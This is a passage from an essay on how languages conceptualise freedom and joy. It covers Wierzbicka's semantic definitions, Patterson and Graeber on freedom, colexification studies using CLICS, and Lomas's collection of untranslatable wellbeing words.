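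The anthropologist Dorothy Lee gave more detail about Wintu, a language of northern California, in her 1959 book *Freedom and Culture*. According to Lee, a Wintu mother says that she went with her baby into the shade, not that she took the baby there. Wintu speakers likewise say that a chief stands with the people, not that he rules them. Lee believed that respect for each person's independence was built into the grammar. If she was right, the Wintu may have cared about not coercing one another without needing a noun for the absence of coercion.

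However, literal translations can mislead. An English speaker who "takes a bath" is not seizing anything, and a Wintu speaker might use "went with" even when the child is struggling. Lee's examples would be stronger with evidence of how Wintu parents and chiefs behaved. Still, her examples suggest that a missing word for freedom could mean either that people accept being ordered about or that hardly anyone orders them about.

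### Did slavery create the ideal?

If people start talking about freedom only when they have lost it or fear losing it, slavery would be an obvious reason for them to start. In *Freedom in the Making of Western Culture* (1991), the sociologist Orlando Patterson argued that freedom became a prized value in ancient Greece and Rome because of how slaves, their masters and other free people experienced slavery.

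Patterson distinguished three ideas of freedom. Personal freedom means that nobody prevents a person from doing what they want, as long as they leave others room to do the same. Civic freedom means taking part in governing one's community. Sovereignal freedom is the power to do as one pleases regardless of what others want, and slave owners have a great deal of it. He suggested that Greek women were the first to value personal freedom, because the victors in early wars often killed the men and enslaved the women.

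The histories of the words fit parts of this account well. Romans defined libertas by contrast with slavery, and volja got much of its force from serfdom. Sovereignal freedom would also explain how the bishop could credit Alexander with "freedom" and Fedotov a tyrant with volja. These uses seem strange to anyone who thinks freedom has always meant a right that everyone shares.

But slavery existed in most parts of the world, and most slave-holding societies did not make freedom their highest ideal. Patterson explained that in many of them the opposite of slavery was belonging. A captive taken from her family wanted a place in a family again, and a person with no ties to anyone was in danger. On this account, the ideal of freedom required both slavery and a society in which a released slave could hope to live well without becoming someone's dependant.

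In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow describe Indigenous Americans who seem to have valued freedom without learning to do so from Greece or Rome. Their best-known case is the Wendat, a people of the Great Lakes region whom the French called Huron. In the 1640s the Jesuit missionary Jérôme Lallemant reported that he knew of no freer people on earth. He complained that Wendat parents did not control their children and that chiefs could not make anyone obey. Graeber and Wengrow identify three freedoms that they think many societies once took for granted: to move away, to disobey orders and to create new social arrangements.

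They also use a set of dialogues that the French soldier Baron de Lahontan published in 1703, in which a Wendat speaker mocks Europeans for living in fear of their superiors. They believe the speaker largely expresses the views of a real statesman, Kandiaronk. Some historians doubt this, since European writers often used foreign characters to criticize their own society. Lallemant is a better witness because he disapproved of what he saw and had no reason to make it sound attractive. Still, "free" was his word, and his report alone doesn't show how the Wendat themselves described their way of life.

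Patterson could reply that the Wendat took captives in war and so knew what it was to be in someone else's power. He could also say that people may refuse to take orders without calling freedom their highest ideal. The second reply protects his thesis about the ideal, but if the Wendat resented being commanded, and raised their children so that they would not have to be commanded, they still valued at least two of the things that the European definitions share. Slavery then helps explain why Greeks and Romans made a political ideal of doing what one wants, but not why people valued doing what they want in the first place.

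### A hard case for freedom

Suppose a learner has grasped only the common theme: I can do what I want, and other people don't stop me. Wierzbicka quotes a 1995 passage from *The Australian* newspaper about a report on limiting alcohol sales in Aboriginal communities. According to the report, the limits would reduce "the absolute freedom of individuals", but Indigenous people increasingly demanded the right to deal with alcohol abuse collectively.

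In a hypothetical town, most residents vote to stop the local shop from selling alcohol. One man who wants a beer after work can no longer buy one, so he is less free by the learner's test. A woman who used to stay indoors on pay nights because drunken men shouted at her in the street can now visit her sister, so she is freer by the same test. A third resident drinks heavily and voted for the ban because he cannot walk past the shop without buying alcohol. He wants a drink and also wants not to want one, and the learner cannot tell from the test which of these wants counts.

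If the national government then overruled the vote, it would prevent the residents from doing what most of them wanted. Whether that would be a gain or a loss of freedom depends on whether "I" can refer to a whole town, which the common theme does not specify.

The parts of the definitions that vary seem more helpful. Someone with the Roman idea might say that people who live under a law they made themselves still have libertas. Someone thinking of today's "liberty" might ask whether the man really believes that drinking is good. To someone thinking of svoboda, the ban is one more rule that cramps people, whoever made it. A Polish speaker probably wouldn't use the word wolność about a beer rule, though he might if a foreign power had imposed it.

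Even these additions would not settle the matter, because English speakers who share the whole modern concept of freedom disagree about such bans. A learner with only the common theme could still predict who would complain and see that the man and the woman were making the same kind of claim, but it could not judge whose claim was stronger.

### Joy, happiness and luck

In 2009, English-language newspapers reported that the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, wanted to measure national happiness. In *What's wrong with «Happiness Studies»?*, Wierzbicka was suspicious because "happiness" translates into French as *bonheur*, and measuring people's *bonheur* sounds rather odd to many French speakers. She found that the French press had mostly written *bien-être*, which means "well-being".

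*Anna Wierzbicka*, a set of lecture slides by Santos (2015), gives Wierzbicka's earlier definitions of "joy" and "happy", which closely follow the approach of her 1999 book, *Emotions across Languages and Cultures*. People who feel joy think "something very good is happening", want it to be happening, and feel something very good as a result. Happy people think that some good things have happened to them, that they wanted things like this to happen, and that they don't want anything else now. They feel something good rather than very good. The good thing that causes joy needn't happen to the person who feels it, so a man may feel joy when he hears that his neighbour's missing child is safe.

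In the later paper, Wierzbicka defines "happiness" both as a lasting state and as an emotion at a particular time. In both definitions, the person thinks that something good is happening to them as they want. Both also include a line about being able to do things as one wants, which is very close to the common theme of the freedom words. If she is right, English speakers' idea of happiness includes a little of the idea of freedom.

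The French and Russian words lack that line but have others. *Bonheur* is a very good feeling that comes with the thought that "things like this don't often happen to people". French speakers might use the word when they meet an old friend again. In an American story about a wedding, the priest gets the whole congregation to hug, and happiness fills the church. Wierzbicka thinks a French writer would be more likely to call this feeling *joie*.

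Russian *sčast'e* is stronger still. People who feel it think that they did not expect anything like this to happen to them and could not want anything more. Russian writers call it sharp or piercing. For example, a young woman swimming in a storm feels it when a wave suddenly lifts her. Many Russians find it funny when a man in a passage translated from English says he feels *sčast'e* as he settles by the fire with good brandy after a day's hunting.

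German *Glück* can mean luck as well as happiness, and so can Norwegian *lykke*, according to the Norwegian dictionary quoted in *Appendix A. Dictionary definitions of happiness across countries*. Freud wrote that Glück, in the strictest sense, comes from the sudden satisfaction of needs that have built up, so it can only be brief. Wierzbicka argues that English "happiness" also used to mean something rare and very good, and that it weakened in the eighteenth century into something most people could hope to have most of the time. English-speaking psychologists who read Freud in translation may therefore have rejected a claim he had not made, that happiness in this weaker sense is almost impossible.

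The Chinese word *xìngfú*, a common translation of "happiness", means roughly a belief that one is loved and cared for, according to *The meaning of "happiness" (xìngfú)*. *Xǐ* and *lè* are closer to "joy". The linguist Zhengdao Ye defines both as including the thought that something good is happening now. The definition of *lè* adds that it is happening because someone is doing something.

Some apparent differences between concepts may really be differences in what people expect from life. Wierzbicka (2004), *A cross-linguistic & cross-cultural perspective*, cites a novel by Ahdaf Soueif in which a woman has left her husband because they were not happy together. Her Egyptian aunt is astonished and asks, "Who's happy, child?" Wierzbicka treats this as a clash between cultures. But the aunt's reply makes sense only if she understands what her niece means by "happy". She just doesn't think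 people can expect it from a marriage.

### What remains of joy

If we remove the rarity, the surprise, the luck and the belief that one is loved, two thoughts remain: "something good is happening" and "I feel something good". The second is more likely to be universal. Wierzbicka proposed in 1999 that every language has a word for FEEL. The Universals Archive's *Universal 2016* records her proposal that every language also has a way to describe some feelings as good and others as bad. She also expects every language to have words comparable to "cry" and "smile".

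Santos reports that Wierzbicka expects every language to have words for feelings connected with three thoughts: "something bad can happen to me", "I want to do something" and "people can think something bad about me". These roughly match fear, anger and shame, but none matches joy. In an earlier article, which NSM Approach summarises, Wierzbicka called happiness an artefact of English, though she left open whether some emotions are universal. So even on her account, all people can say that they feel something good, but some may not have a word that distinguishes joy from other good feelings.

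The remainder does not identify it. In her slides, Santos gives students a definition without its label and asks them to name the feeling: a person thought that something bad would happen, felt bad because of this, now knows that it will not happen, and feels something good. The answer is relief. A woman who hears that her tumour is harmless also thinks that something good is happening, because she is getting good news. Only her earlier fear distinguishes her relief from joy, and the remainder does not include that fear.

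Contentment is even harder to separate from joy. The man with his brandy feels something good because something good is happening, but most English speakers would call him contented, not joyful. Only the word VERY in the full definition of "joy" excludes him, and it may not be enough to exclude all contentment. A grandmother watching her family sleep might think that this is very good, and feel something very good, while being perfectly calm. She seems to lack the high arousal of joy, and VERY describes only how good the feeling is.

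A linguist could add a line about the body, or about wanting to jump and shout. But definitions quickly become long when they have to capture such differences, and the one for the emotion of sčast'e already has thirteen lines. Wierzbicka has also changed her mind about where some lines belong. Her earlier definition of "happy" included not wanting anything else now, but in the later paper, a similar line about not being able to want anything more helps distinguish Russian sčast'e from English "happiness". "Happy" and "happiness" may really differ in this way, but a critic could fairly ask whether the line describes the words or the contrast Wierzbicka wanted to draw.

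Definitions of this kind are not simply arbitrary, though. The psychologist Michael Bamberg, who criticised Wierzbicka's approach, asked American children to explain what it is to be angry. One explanation was that somebody did something to you and you didn't like it, which is close to part of her definition. This suggests that her definition reflects how English speakers think about anger. The children's answers cannot show that it is free of English assumptions, because they spoke English too.

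### A hard case for joy

In December 1849, soldiers led Fyodor Dostoevsky and other political prisoners to a square in St Petersburg to be shot. At the last moment an officer announced that the tsar had spared their lives and was sending them to Siberia. The tsar had planned this in advance. That same day, Dostoevsky wrote to his brother that life was a gift and that life was sčast'e.

His feeling was joy under the common remainder, because something good was happening and he felt something good. It also fits the definition of relief, because he had expected to die and now knew that he would not. Both full definitions can be true of him at once, so a learner that knew them could not use them to decide between joy and relief. It may not need to, since we would expect a man in that position to feel both. His letter suggests that the relief soon became something more like delight in being alive.

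The learner would do worse if it had to decide how to treat people. If it knew only the remainder and wanted to give someone joy, a staged execution followed by a reprieve would seem an excellent method, since few things produce such a strong good feeling so reliably. The learner would have identified the prisoner's feeling well enough but left out the terror before it. To see why the tsar's reprieve was cruel, it would have to ask what the prisoners wanted for their whole lives, and whether anyone would agree to be that frightened just to feel the joy of being spared.

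## Emotion words that share meanings: evidence from 2,474 languages

Writing a careful definition of one value word can take weeks, so nobody has defined "joy" in thousands of languages. It is faster to compare which meanings share a word in each language, because a program can search for such words without anyone defining them first. Russian speakers, for example, use *ruka* for both "hand" and "arm". This is called *colexification*, a concept the linguist Alexandre François introduced in 2008. If people in many unrelated communities use one word for two feelings, they may see those feelings as alike.

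### What a shared word can show

Persian *ænduh* can mean either grief or regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of Dagestan in southern Russia, *dard* can mean grief or anxiety. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) suggests that Persian speakers may think of grief as more like regret, and Dargwa speakers as more like anxiety. It cites an earlier study of 81 languages by Youn and colleagues, in which "water" was more likely to share a word with "sea" than with "sun". In that case, the shared words reflected a real similarity between water and the sea.

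The evidence on emotions comes from the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications (CLICS), which combines word lists collected by many linguists. Each list gives a language's words for concepts such as "hand" and "grief", often hundreds of them. A program finds words that appear more than once in the same list, but it cannot determine why they do.

Sometimes two meanings share a word by accident. English "bear", for example, can mean an animal or "endure", which are not similar ideas. CLICS's *Colexifications for "FATHER" and "SLAVE"* lists a single form, *apa*, for both concepts in Konyak, a language of north-eastern India. It seems more likely that these are two unrelated words that happen to sound the same than that the overlap reflects Konyak family life.

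Other matches seem to be errors. In CLICS's *Colexifications for "LAUGH" and "WANT"*, one of the two examples is Kimbunga, an African language whose words are listed as *ku(heka)* and *ku(daila)*. The program apparently ignored the bracketed parts and matched *ku*, a verb prefix in many related languages.

Even when a language really does use one word for two meanings, its speakers may not see them as similar. CLICS's *Colexifications for "KEEP" and "LET GO OR SET FREE"* lists *muken* for both meanings in Selice Romani. A verb with a broad meaning like "leave" or "let" could cover both, but a learner would be badly wrong to conclude that keeping a prisoner is much like releasing one.

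Borrowing can also make one piece of evidence look like several. If ten neighbouring languages each use one word for both grief and anxiety, but nine of them copied the tenth, they count as one piece of evidence. Speakers can copy a foreign word, as the English did when they took "joy" from French, or they can keep their own word and copy only the foreign word's range of meanings. World Loanword Database's *Meaning 16.23* gives words for "happy" a borrowed score of 0.18, where 0 means no evidence of borrowing and 1 means clear evidence. Most of these words therefore seem to be native, but the score wouldn't detect whether their range of meanings was copied.

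Word lists can also merge concepts that speakers keep apart. The Intercontinental Dictionary Series (IDS) was the main source for the first version of CLICS. IDS entry 16-230 covers "joyful, glad, happy", and its Russian version gives both *sčastlivyj*, from *sčast'e*, and *radostnyj*, which is closer to "joyful". CLICS files the whole entry under HAPPY. If Wierzbicka is right that joy and *sčast'e* differ, the difference would not appear in this entry, because the list combined the meanings before anyone asked speakers for their words.

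Researchers usually discard any link that occurs in fewer than three languages or three language families. This removes most accidental links and some that come from borrowing, but it doesn't correct for merged concepts, since linguists in every region may have used the same list.

Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021), in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning*, tested whether the remaining links carry information about feeling. They took English words that people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance (roughly how much control a word suggests), and estimated each word's ratings from those of the words linked to it. The estimates correlated positively with the real ratings, and were about as good as those from machine-learning methods trained on a large collection of text.

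Di Natale and colleagues used CLICS and two networks they built from online dictionaries. If one dictionary translates "joy" as German *Freude* and another translates *Freude* as "pleasure", their method links "joy" to "pleasure". One of these networks covers almost 28,000 English words, compared with 1,647 concepts in the version of CLICS they used. But the network draws on only 19 languages from four families, compared with 2,271 languages from 200 families in that version of CLICS.

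The estimates would have failed if most shared words were accidents, so people do tend to use one word for things that English speakers find similarly pleasant or exciting. But this similarity is fairly loose, since words with clearly different meanings, such as "kiss" and "holiday", might get much the same ratings.

### Comparing twenty language families

Jackson and colleagues used a version of CLICS that covered 24 emotion concepts and 2,474 languages, over a third of the world's total. They drew one network for all the languages and one for each of 20 language families. A family is a group of languages with a common ancestor, such as Indo-European, or Austronesian, which stretches from Madagascar to Hawaii.

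In each network, every emotion concept is a point. A line joins two points if some language uses one word for both, and the line is heavier if more languages do. A program divided the points into clusters, with many lines inside each cluster and few between them. If "joy" meant the same in every language family, it should be clustered with mostly the same concepts in each network.

The researchers compared two families using the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how closely two groupings of the same things agree. Suppose one family groups six concepts as {joy, love, hope} and {anger, fear, grief}, and another groups them as {joy, hope}, {love, grief} and {anger, fear}.

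Six concepts make 15 possible pairs. The first family puts 6 of these pairs together and the second puts 3 together. Only two pairs, joy with hope and anger with fear, are together in both. Some agreement would occur by luck. If someone shuffled the concepts at random but kept the sizes of the clusters, the expected number of shared pairs would be 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2. The index compares the real agreement with this figure:

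Index = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (average pairs − expected pairs)

Here "average pairs" is the average of 6 and 3, or 4.5, so the score is (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or about 0.24. Identical groupings score 1, groupings that agree no more than chance score about 0, and a negative score means less agreement than chance.

The real families agreed less than the two in this example. Jackson and colleagues also calculated the index for colour concepts, which linguists have long compared across languages:

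| | All pairs of families | Stricter sample |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion concepts | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Colour concepts | 0.35 | 0.41 |

When a language family has few recorded links between concepts, many concepts end up in clusters of their own. This lowers the index even if the family's speakers think about emotions much as others do. For the stricter sample, Jackson and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs of families whose groupings were more alike than chance would explain. Judging from their statistics, this left 57 of 190 pairs for emotions. The average rose, as expected, because the rule removed the least similar pairs. The low average for all pairs may exaggerate the differences between families, but the average among the most similar pairs, 0.22, is still low.

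Language families group emotions differently. "Anxiety" was close to "fear" in the Tai-Kadai languages of South-East Asia and southern China, but closer to "grief" and "regret" in the Austroasiatic languages. "Anger" was linked to "envy" in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian languages. *The Meaning of Emotion* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2019) adds that Austronesian languages connect "surprise" closely with "fear", while Tai-Kadai languages connect it with "hope" and "want".

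Language families that were geographically closer tended to group emotions more similarly. The correlation between distance and the index of similarity was −0.26 across all pairs and −0.29 in the stricter sample. Jackson and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn emotion concepts partly from their ancestors and neighbours. But a correlation of −0.26 is weak, with distance accounting for only about 7% of the variation in the index, and the 190 pairs are not independent because they come from only 20 families.

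### What the families have in common

Despite these differences, pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom shared a cluster. To find out what explained the clusters, Jackson and colleagues recruited 200 people online to rate emotion concepts from 1 to 10 on six scales: valence, arousal, dominance, certainty, sociality, and whether an emotion makes people approach something or avoid it. Concepticon's *Concept list Jackson 2019 24* notes that only 20 of the 24 concepts have ratings, because the researchers carried out the study before the data grew.

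The researchers used the ratings in a statistical model to predict which cluster each emotion belonged to. They then removed one scale at a time and measured how much worse the fit became. Removing valence worsened the fit by 323.5 points on average, and removing arousal worsened it by 208.8. Removing any other scale worsened it by no more than 36. Valence was the best predictor in 13 language families, and arousal was the best in the other six they could test. They could not fit the model to the twentieth family, Nuclear-Macro-Je, because only one of its clusters contained more than one emotion.

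Some Austronesian languages use one word for "pity" and "love", an exception to the split between pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Māori *aroha*, for example, can mean love, but also compassion for someone who is suffering. Jackson and colleagues infer that speakers of these languages may see pity as more positive than English speakers do, or love as more negative. Alternatively, the word may refer to the tenderness in both feelings, such as the love and pity of a woman who sits up all night with her sick child. Valence would then be a poor guide to what the word means.

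The statistical test probably makes valence and arousal look more important than they are. It measured how well each scale distinguished the clusters of emotions from five neutral words: "ordinary", "nondescript", "indifferent", "neutral" and "impartial". Such words suggest nothing very pleasant, unpleasant or exciting, so these two scales had an advantage. A fairer test would predict which of two emotional clusters a concept belonged to. But this flaw doesn't explain why pleasant and unpleasant emotions so rarely shared a cluster, because that pattern doesn't depend on the neutral words.

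The ratings also came from one group of internet users, not from speakers of the 2,474 languages. This is less of a problem than it seems, because if "grief" were a very bad translation for most of those languages, one group's ratings of "grief" would have predicted little about which emotion words those languages group it with. The ratings did predict the groupings in 19 language families, which suggests that people everywhere separate good feelings from bad ones.

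Valence and arousal alone still cannot distinguish joy from excitement, since a gambler's excitement as his horse takes the lead can be just as pleasant and intense as joy. Adding the other four scales might help a little, but they predicted so little about the clusters that they do not seem to be shared across languages.

Jackson and colleagues argue that valence and arousal are important because they reflect processes that signal when the human body has moved out of balance. If so, we would expect all humans, and perhaps many animals, to notice both. A mind without a body to keep in balance would not have this reason to group feelings by valence and arousal, though it could learn the grouping by studying us.

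### One concept or two?

In *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, the psychologist Majid called the study the most ambitious comparison of emotion concepts so far. She also questioned what the lines in the networks connect.

Some languages have a single word for all colours from green to blue. Majid finds it simpler to say that their speakers have one broad concept, "grue", than that they have separate concepts of green and blue but use one word for both. Similarly, Persian speakers may have one concept, expressed by the word *ænduh*, that English speakers divide into grief and regret. If so, the points in a Persian network are English concepts, and a line between two of them shows only that English makes a distinction that Persian doesn't.

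Linguists face the same choice when one word seems to express two semantic primes, and it can help to ask speakers questions that a word list can't answer. An English speaker can sensibly say that a bat is not a bat, meaning that the animal is not the thing for hitting balls, because the word has two meanings. If Persian speakers accepted a similar remark about two kinds of *ænduh*, this would suggest that the word has two meanings for them. If the remark sounded like nonsense to them, Majid's reading would be more plausible.

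The answer also affects what we should conclude about a shared core. If speakers everywhere have separate concepts of love and pity, they differ only in how they name them. If some speakers have a single broader concept, then "love" as English speakers understand it is not universal.

Majid's second objection is that the link with geography may come from how the words were collected. Most small languages are known mainly through word lists. A linguist usually works in one region and asks for words through the language that people there use with outsiders. A linguist who collects lists in ten New Guinea villages through Tok Pisin might make the same mistakes in all ten. Neighbouring languages would then look alike because the same person described them. This seems a serious alternative explanation for such a weak correlation.

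Jackson and colleagues argue that faulty methods are unlikely to explain the variation, and they use colour concepts as a check. If bad translation were the main cause of the disagreement about emotions, it should have affected colours too, yet the language families agreed much more about colours. The check is useful but not decisive, because colours are easier to translate. A linguist can show someone a green card and ask what colour it is, but can't show them regret in the same way. Some of the gap between 0.09 and 0.35 could therefore come from extra confusion over emotion words.

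Majid accepts that emotion words vary a great deal, and suspects the study may have missed some of the variation. She cites research in which people from Western cultures describe ideal happiness as upbeat, while people from Eastern cultures prefer something calmer. If so, a typical case of "happy" may involve high arousal in one place and low arousal in another, even where the translation seems perfect. She adds that the networks show how people conceptualise emotions, which may not match how they experience them. People with one word for grief and regret might still experience them as quite different emotions.

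### Changes over time

Languages in the same region may resemble each other because they inherited a pattern from a common ancestor or because their speakers copied it from neighbours. Jackson and colleagues could not separate these causes, since related languages also tend to be close together. *Patterns of Persistence and Diffusibility across the World's Languages* (2024) uses colexified emotion concepts to compare how strongly patterns persist within language families with how easily they spread through contact. The difference matters for anyone looking for a common core, because a pattern that spreads easily could become common across a continent without reflecting anything in human nature.

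Xu, Stellar and Xu (2021), in *Evolution of emotion semantics*, looked at change within a language instead. For 123 English and 112 French emotion nouns, they compared how people used each word in books of the 1890s and of the 1990s. They found the 100 words with the most similar patterns of use in each decade and counted how many were the same:

Rate of change = 1 − (neighbours in both decades / neighbours in either decade)

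For instance, if 60 of a word's 100 neighbours stay the same, the two lists together contain 140 distinct neighbours, and the rate is 1 − 60/140, or about 0.57.

Words for typical emotions changed less than words for marginal ones. In earlier studies, students had rated how clearly each word named an emotion, and "joy" counts as more typical than "optimism". Xu and colleagues couldn't survey people from the 1890s, so they estimated typicality for that decade from how close a word's use was to the average for all emotion words. The correlation between typicality and change was −0.58 in both languages. "Joy", "anger" and "fear" were fairly stable, while "zest", "exhilaration" and "hysteria" changed more. The effect remained after Xu and colleagues allowed for how common and how pleasant each word was. It also remained when they counted only other emotion words as neighbours, so non-emotional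 meanings, such as lemon zest, don't explain it.

"Awe" changed in meaning more than "disgust" did, although people used the two words about equally often. In the 1890s both were close in meaning to words like "sadness", "anger" and "fear". By the 1990s "disgust" was still close to those words, but "awe" had moved closer to "love" and "happiness". An emotion word can therefore shift from an unpleasant meaning to a pleasant one within a few generations, which makes the Austronesian word for pity and love seem less unusual.

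Xu and colleagues suggest that typical emotions change less because they have clearer biological and social functions. The result fits the idea that "joy" has a stable core, but English and French are neighbours with a long shared history, and they share the word. A century is also a short time, and Wierzbicka believes that the meaning of "happiness" weakened in the eighteenth century, long before the period Xu and colleagues compared.

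### Joy and freedom in the database

The newest version, CLICS⁴, came out in 2025 and covers 3,447 language varieties. *CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application* (Tjuka, Forkel and List, 2026) describes how it differs from earlier versions, which had attracted criticism. CLICS⁴ leaves out varieties with too few basic words, and records both when a language has separate words for two concepts and when information is missing. Earlier versions recorded only shared words, so if they listed no shared word for joy and love in a language, either the language had separate words for them or the information was missing.

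When a word list has a single entry for "arm or hand", CLICS⁴ now counts the word given as meaning both. This makes counts more realistic for languages like Russian, but it may create a new problem. If linguists treated "joyful, glad, happy" the same way, every language on such a list would appear to use one word for all three, whether or not its speakers do. Tjuka and colleagues regard this version as a final step and would rather help researchers run their own analyses than keep updating one website.

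The entries closest to joy are CLICS's *Concept HAPPY* and CLICS's *Concept DELIGHT*. Those that bear on freedom include CLICS's *Concept LET GO OR SET FREE* and CLICS's *Concept SLAVE* in the new version, and CLICS's *Concept LIBERATE*, CLICS's *Concept FREE* and CLICS's *Concept FREEMAN* in the 2020 version. The numbers in the table count the links between each concept and the meanings that share its word:

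| Concept | Version | Main meanings that share its word |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPY | 2025 | LIKE (15), GOOD (6), LOVE (5), PROUD (3), LAUGH (3) |
| DELIGHT | 2025 | None listed |
| LET GO OR SET FREE | 2025 | SEND (26), UNTIE (24), ALLOW OR PERMIT (16), DROP (15) |
| SLAVE | 2025 | SERVANT (44), PRISONER (11) |
| LIBERATE | 2020 | LET GO OR SET FREE (13), ACQUIT (5), UNTIE (4), DROP (3) |
| FREE | 2020 | None listed |
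| FREEMAN | 2020 | MAN (4) |

HAPPY mostly shares words with pleasant or approving concepts. It also has single links to DEER, SKIRT and FRIDAY, which look like accidents, and to BAD and UGLY. CLICS gives examples of the link with GOOD from languages in four families, including Panare in Venezuela and Mlabri in Thailand and Laos, whose speakers can hardly have borrowed it from each other. This link fits the thought that remained after comparing definitions of joy, "I feel something good".

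These links don't distinguish joy from other good feelings, though. CLICS defines HAPPY as a feeling of satisfaction, enjoyment or well-being, which includes quiet contentment. LAUGH is the only common link that suggests excitement, and it has just three examples, compared with two for FUR. To separate joy from contentment, researchers need evidence from outside such lists, such as how people use the words in large collections of text.

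The concept most relevant to freedom is FREE, which CLICS defines as "able to act at will" and not under compulsion. This is close to the common theme of the European freedom words, but the 2020 version lists no other meanings that share a word with FREE. Languages may keep it separate, but it seems more likely that few linguists ask for it, since lists of basic vocabulary usually favour things like water and hands.

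There is much more evidence about the act of setting free. The links with UNTIE suggest that people in many places connect freedom with the removal of a physical restraint, as Russian *svoboda* suggests loosening. *Patterns of Closeness and Abstractness in Colexifications* (2023), on Indigenous languages of the Americas, notes that words with concrete meanings often acquire abstract ones later. A word for untying a goat might come to mean freeing a prisoner, and eventually a nation. The links with ALLOW OR PERMIT suggest a connection with permission, which involves a second person who could have refused.

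But LET GO OR SET FREE is a merged concept, which includes ceasing to hold something. We cannot tell from the count how many of the 24 links with UNTIE involve a word that people would use for freeing a captive, and how many involve one they would use only for letting go of a rope. The links with DROP show that the shared words can apply to things without wishes, such as a cup that someone drops. The European definitions all include what the free person wants, but these links give no evidence that the shared words do.

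The words for people are more suggestive. SLAVE shares a word with SERVANT far more often than with PRISONER, so speakers seem to connect slavery more with working for someone than with being locked up. This would fit Patterson's point that in many societies the opposite of slavery was belonging to a family rather than being left alone.

CLICS's *Colexifications for "FREEMAN" and "MAN"* lists four languages that use one word for both a free man and a man: Basque, Old English, and two languages of Brazil, Aikanã and Gavião. Anglo-Saxon England had many slaves, so the Old English word *ceorl* may show that people regarded a free man as the ordinary case and needed a special word only for someone who was not free. The match could have a different cause in a society that has never had slaves, where speakers may simply answer "man" when a linguist asks for their word for "freeman".

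## Words without translations, and how closely translations match

CLICS can compare only the concepts on its word lists, and the lists leave out many words that matter to the people who use them. A linguist could collect Portuguese words for "grief" and "happy" without recording *saudade*, a longing for someone or something absent. People often call such words untranslatable. They may mean that another language has no single-word equivalent, that nobody can adequately explain the word in that language, or that outsiders cannot understand it at all.

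### What "untranslatable" can mean

Spanish speakers call the time they spend talking at the table after a meal the *sobremesa*. English has no single word for this, but an English speaker can understand it from that sentence. *Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses *sobremesa* to illustrate a translator's options when a word is missing: keep the Spanish word, copy its parts ("over-table"), paraphrase it, or keep it and add an explanation.

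Bremerman and colleagues used a language model to write 2,600 Spanish and Japanese sentences that are hard to translate for reasons such as puns or greeting customs. The model translated each sentence into English in seven ways, and bilingual people ranked the translations for a sample of the sentences. On average, they preferred translations with an added explanation, apparently because they thought a plain translation left something out and a few more words could help. But they already knew Spanish or Japanese, so their preference doesn't show that the explanation would be enough for someone who didn't.

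Missing words are also less common than their fame suggests, at least between Korean and English. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, define a *lexical gap* as a concept for which a language has no single word, even if a phrase would express it. They selected emotion adjectives from *EVOKE* (2026), a database of about 1,400 emotion words in each language. Of the Korean adjectives they selected, 19 had no single-word equivalent in English and 209 had exactly one. Of the English adjectives, 27 had no single-word equivalent in Korean and 235 had exactly one. One of the 27 is "lovesick", which is easy to explain. Jung and colleagues left out words with several equivalents, so the real share of gaps is probably even lower.

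Most famous untranslatable words are like "lovesick". Articles about them nearly always explain them, usually in one sentence. English speakers had no word for pleasure at someone else's misfortune until they borrowed *Schadenfreude* from German, but they understand the explanation because they know the feeling.

Some languages have no exact word for a common emotion. *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well language models understand emotions in different cultures, cites earlier work that found no direct word for "sadness" in Tahitian and no exact term for "surprise" in Amharic. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Robert Levy met people in Tahiti who had lost someone they loved and said they felt heavy, tired or unwell. They may have understood this reaction to loss more as an illness than as an emotion.

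Whether a paraphrase is adequate depends on its purpose. In Scientific American's *The Magic of "Untranslatable" Words*, the psychologist Tim Lomas writes that some translators think no word is truly translatable, because even *amour* and "love" have different associations, while others think any word can be translated, because a few sentences can explain it. A plain explanation can be enough for someone learning a concept, who mainly needs to know when the word applies, but useless to someone translating a poem, who may need the associations.

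The claim that outsiders cannot understand a word at all is much stronger. It follows from the strict form of linguistic relativity, the theory that our language determines what we can think. But every native speaker had to learn the word as a child, and immigrants often learn to use such words well. Learning some words may take years of living among the people who use them, as Quine also advised his translator to do.

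### Tim Lomas's list of wellbeing words

Lomas has made the largest collection of untranslatable words about wellbeing. He works in positive psychology, the study of what makes life go well, and worried that the field relied too heavily on ideas that happen to have English names.

*Towards a positive cross-cultural lexicography* (2016) presents 216 words judged to have no exact English equivalent, collected from academic publications, websites and other sources. The paper calls its search "quasi-systematic" because psychology journals contained too little material for a standard review. It sorts the words by similarity of meaning into three groups, each with two parts: feelings (positive and complex), relationships (intimacy and concern for others) and character (personal resources and spirituality).

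The list grew quickly after he put it on a website and invited suggestions:

| Date | Words | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 216 | Three main groups |
| Later in 2016 | 601 | 72 languages |
| 2017 | Nearly 1,000 | Nearly 120 languages |
| 2020 | Over 1,600 | Twelve categories |

The latest figure comes from *Towards a cross-cultural lexical map of wellbeing* (2020), in which Lomas added six categories, including aesthetics, connection with nature, and understanding.

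In *The spectrum of positive affect*, Lomas (2017) examined 134 words for positive feelings from 35 languages. He arranged them in seven themes, roughly from least to most intense: peace, contentment, cosiness, savouring, revelry, joy or euphoria, and bliss. "Joy" is therefore only one part of a range that other languages divide more finely. For example, Chinese has an expression for a mind as tranquil as still water, and Danish has *arbejdsglæde*, pleasure from work. An English speaker can recognise both feelings from these descriptions.

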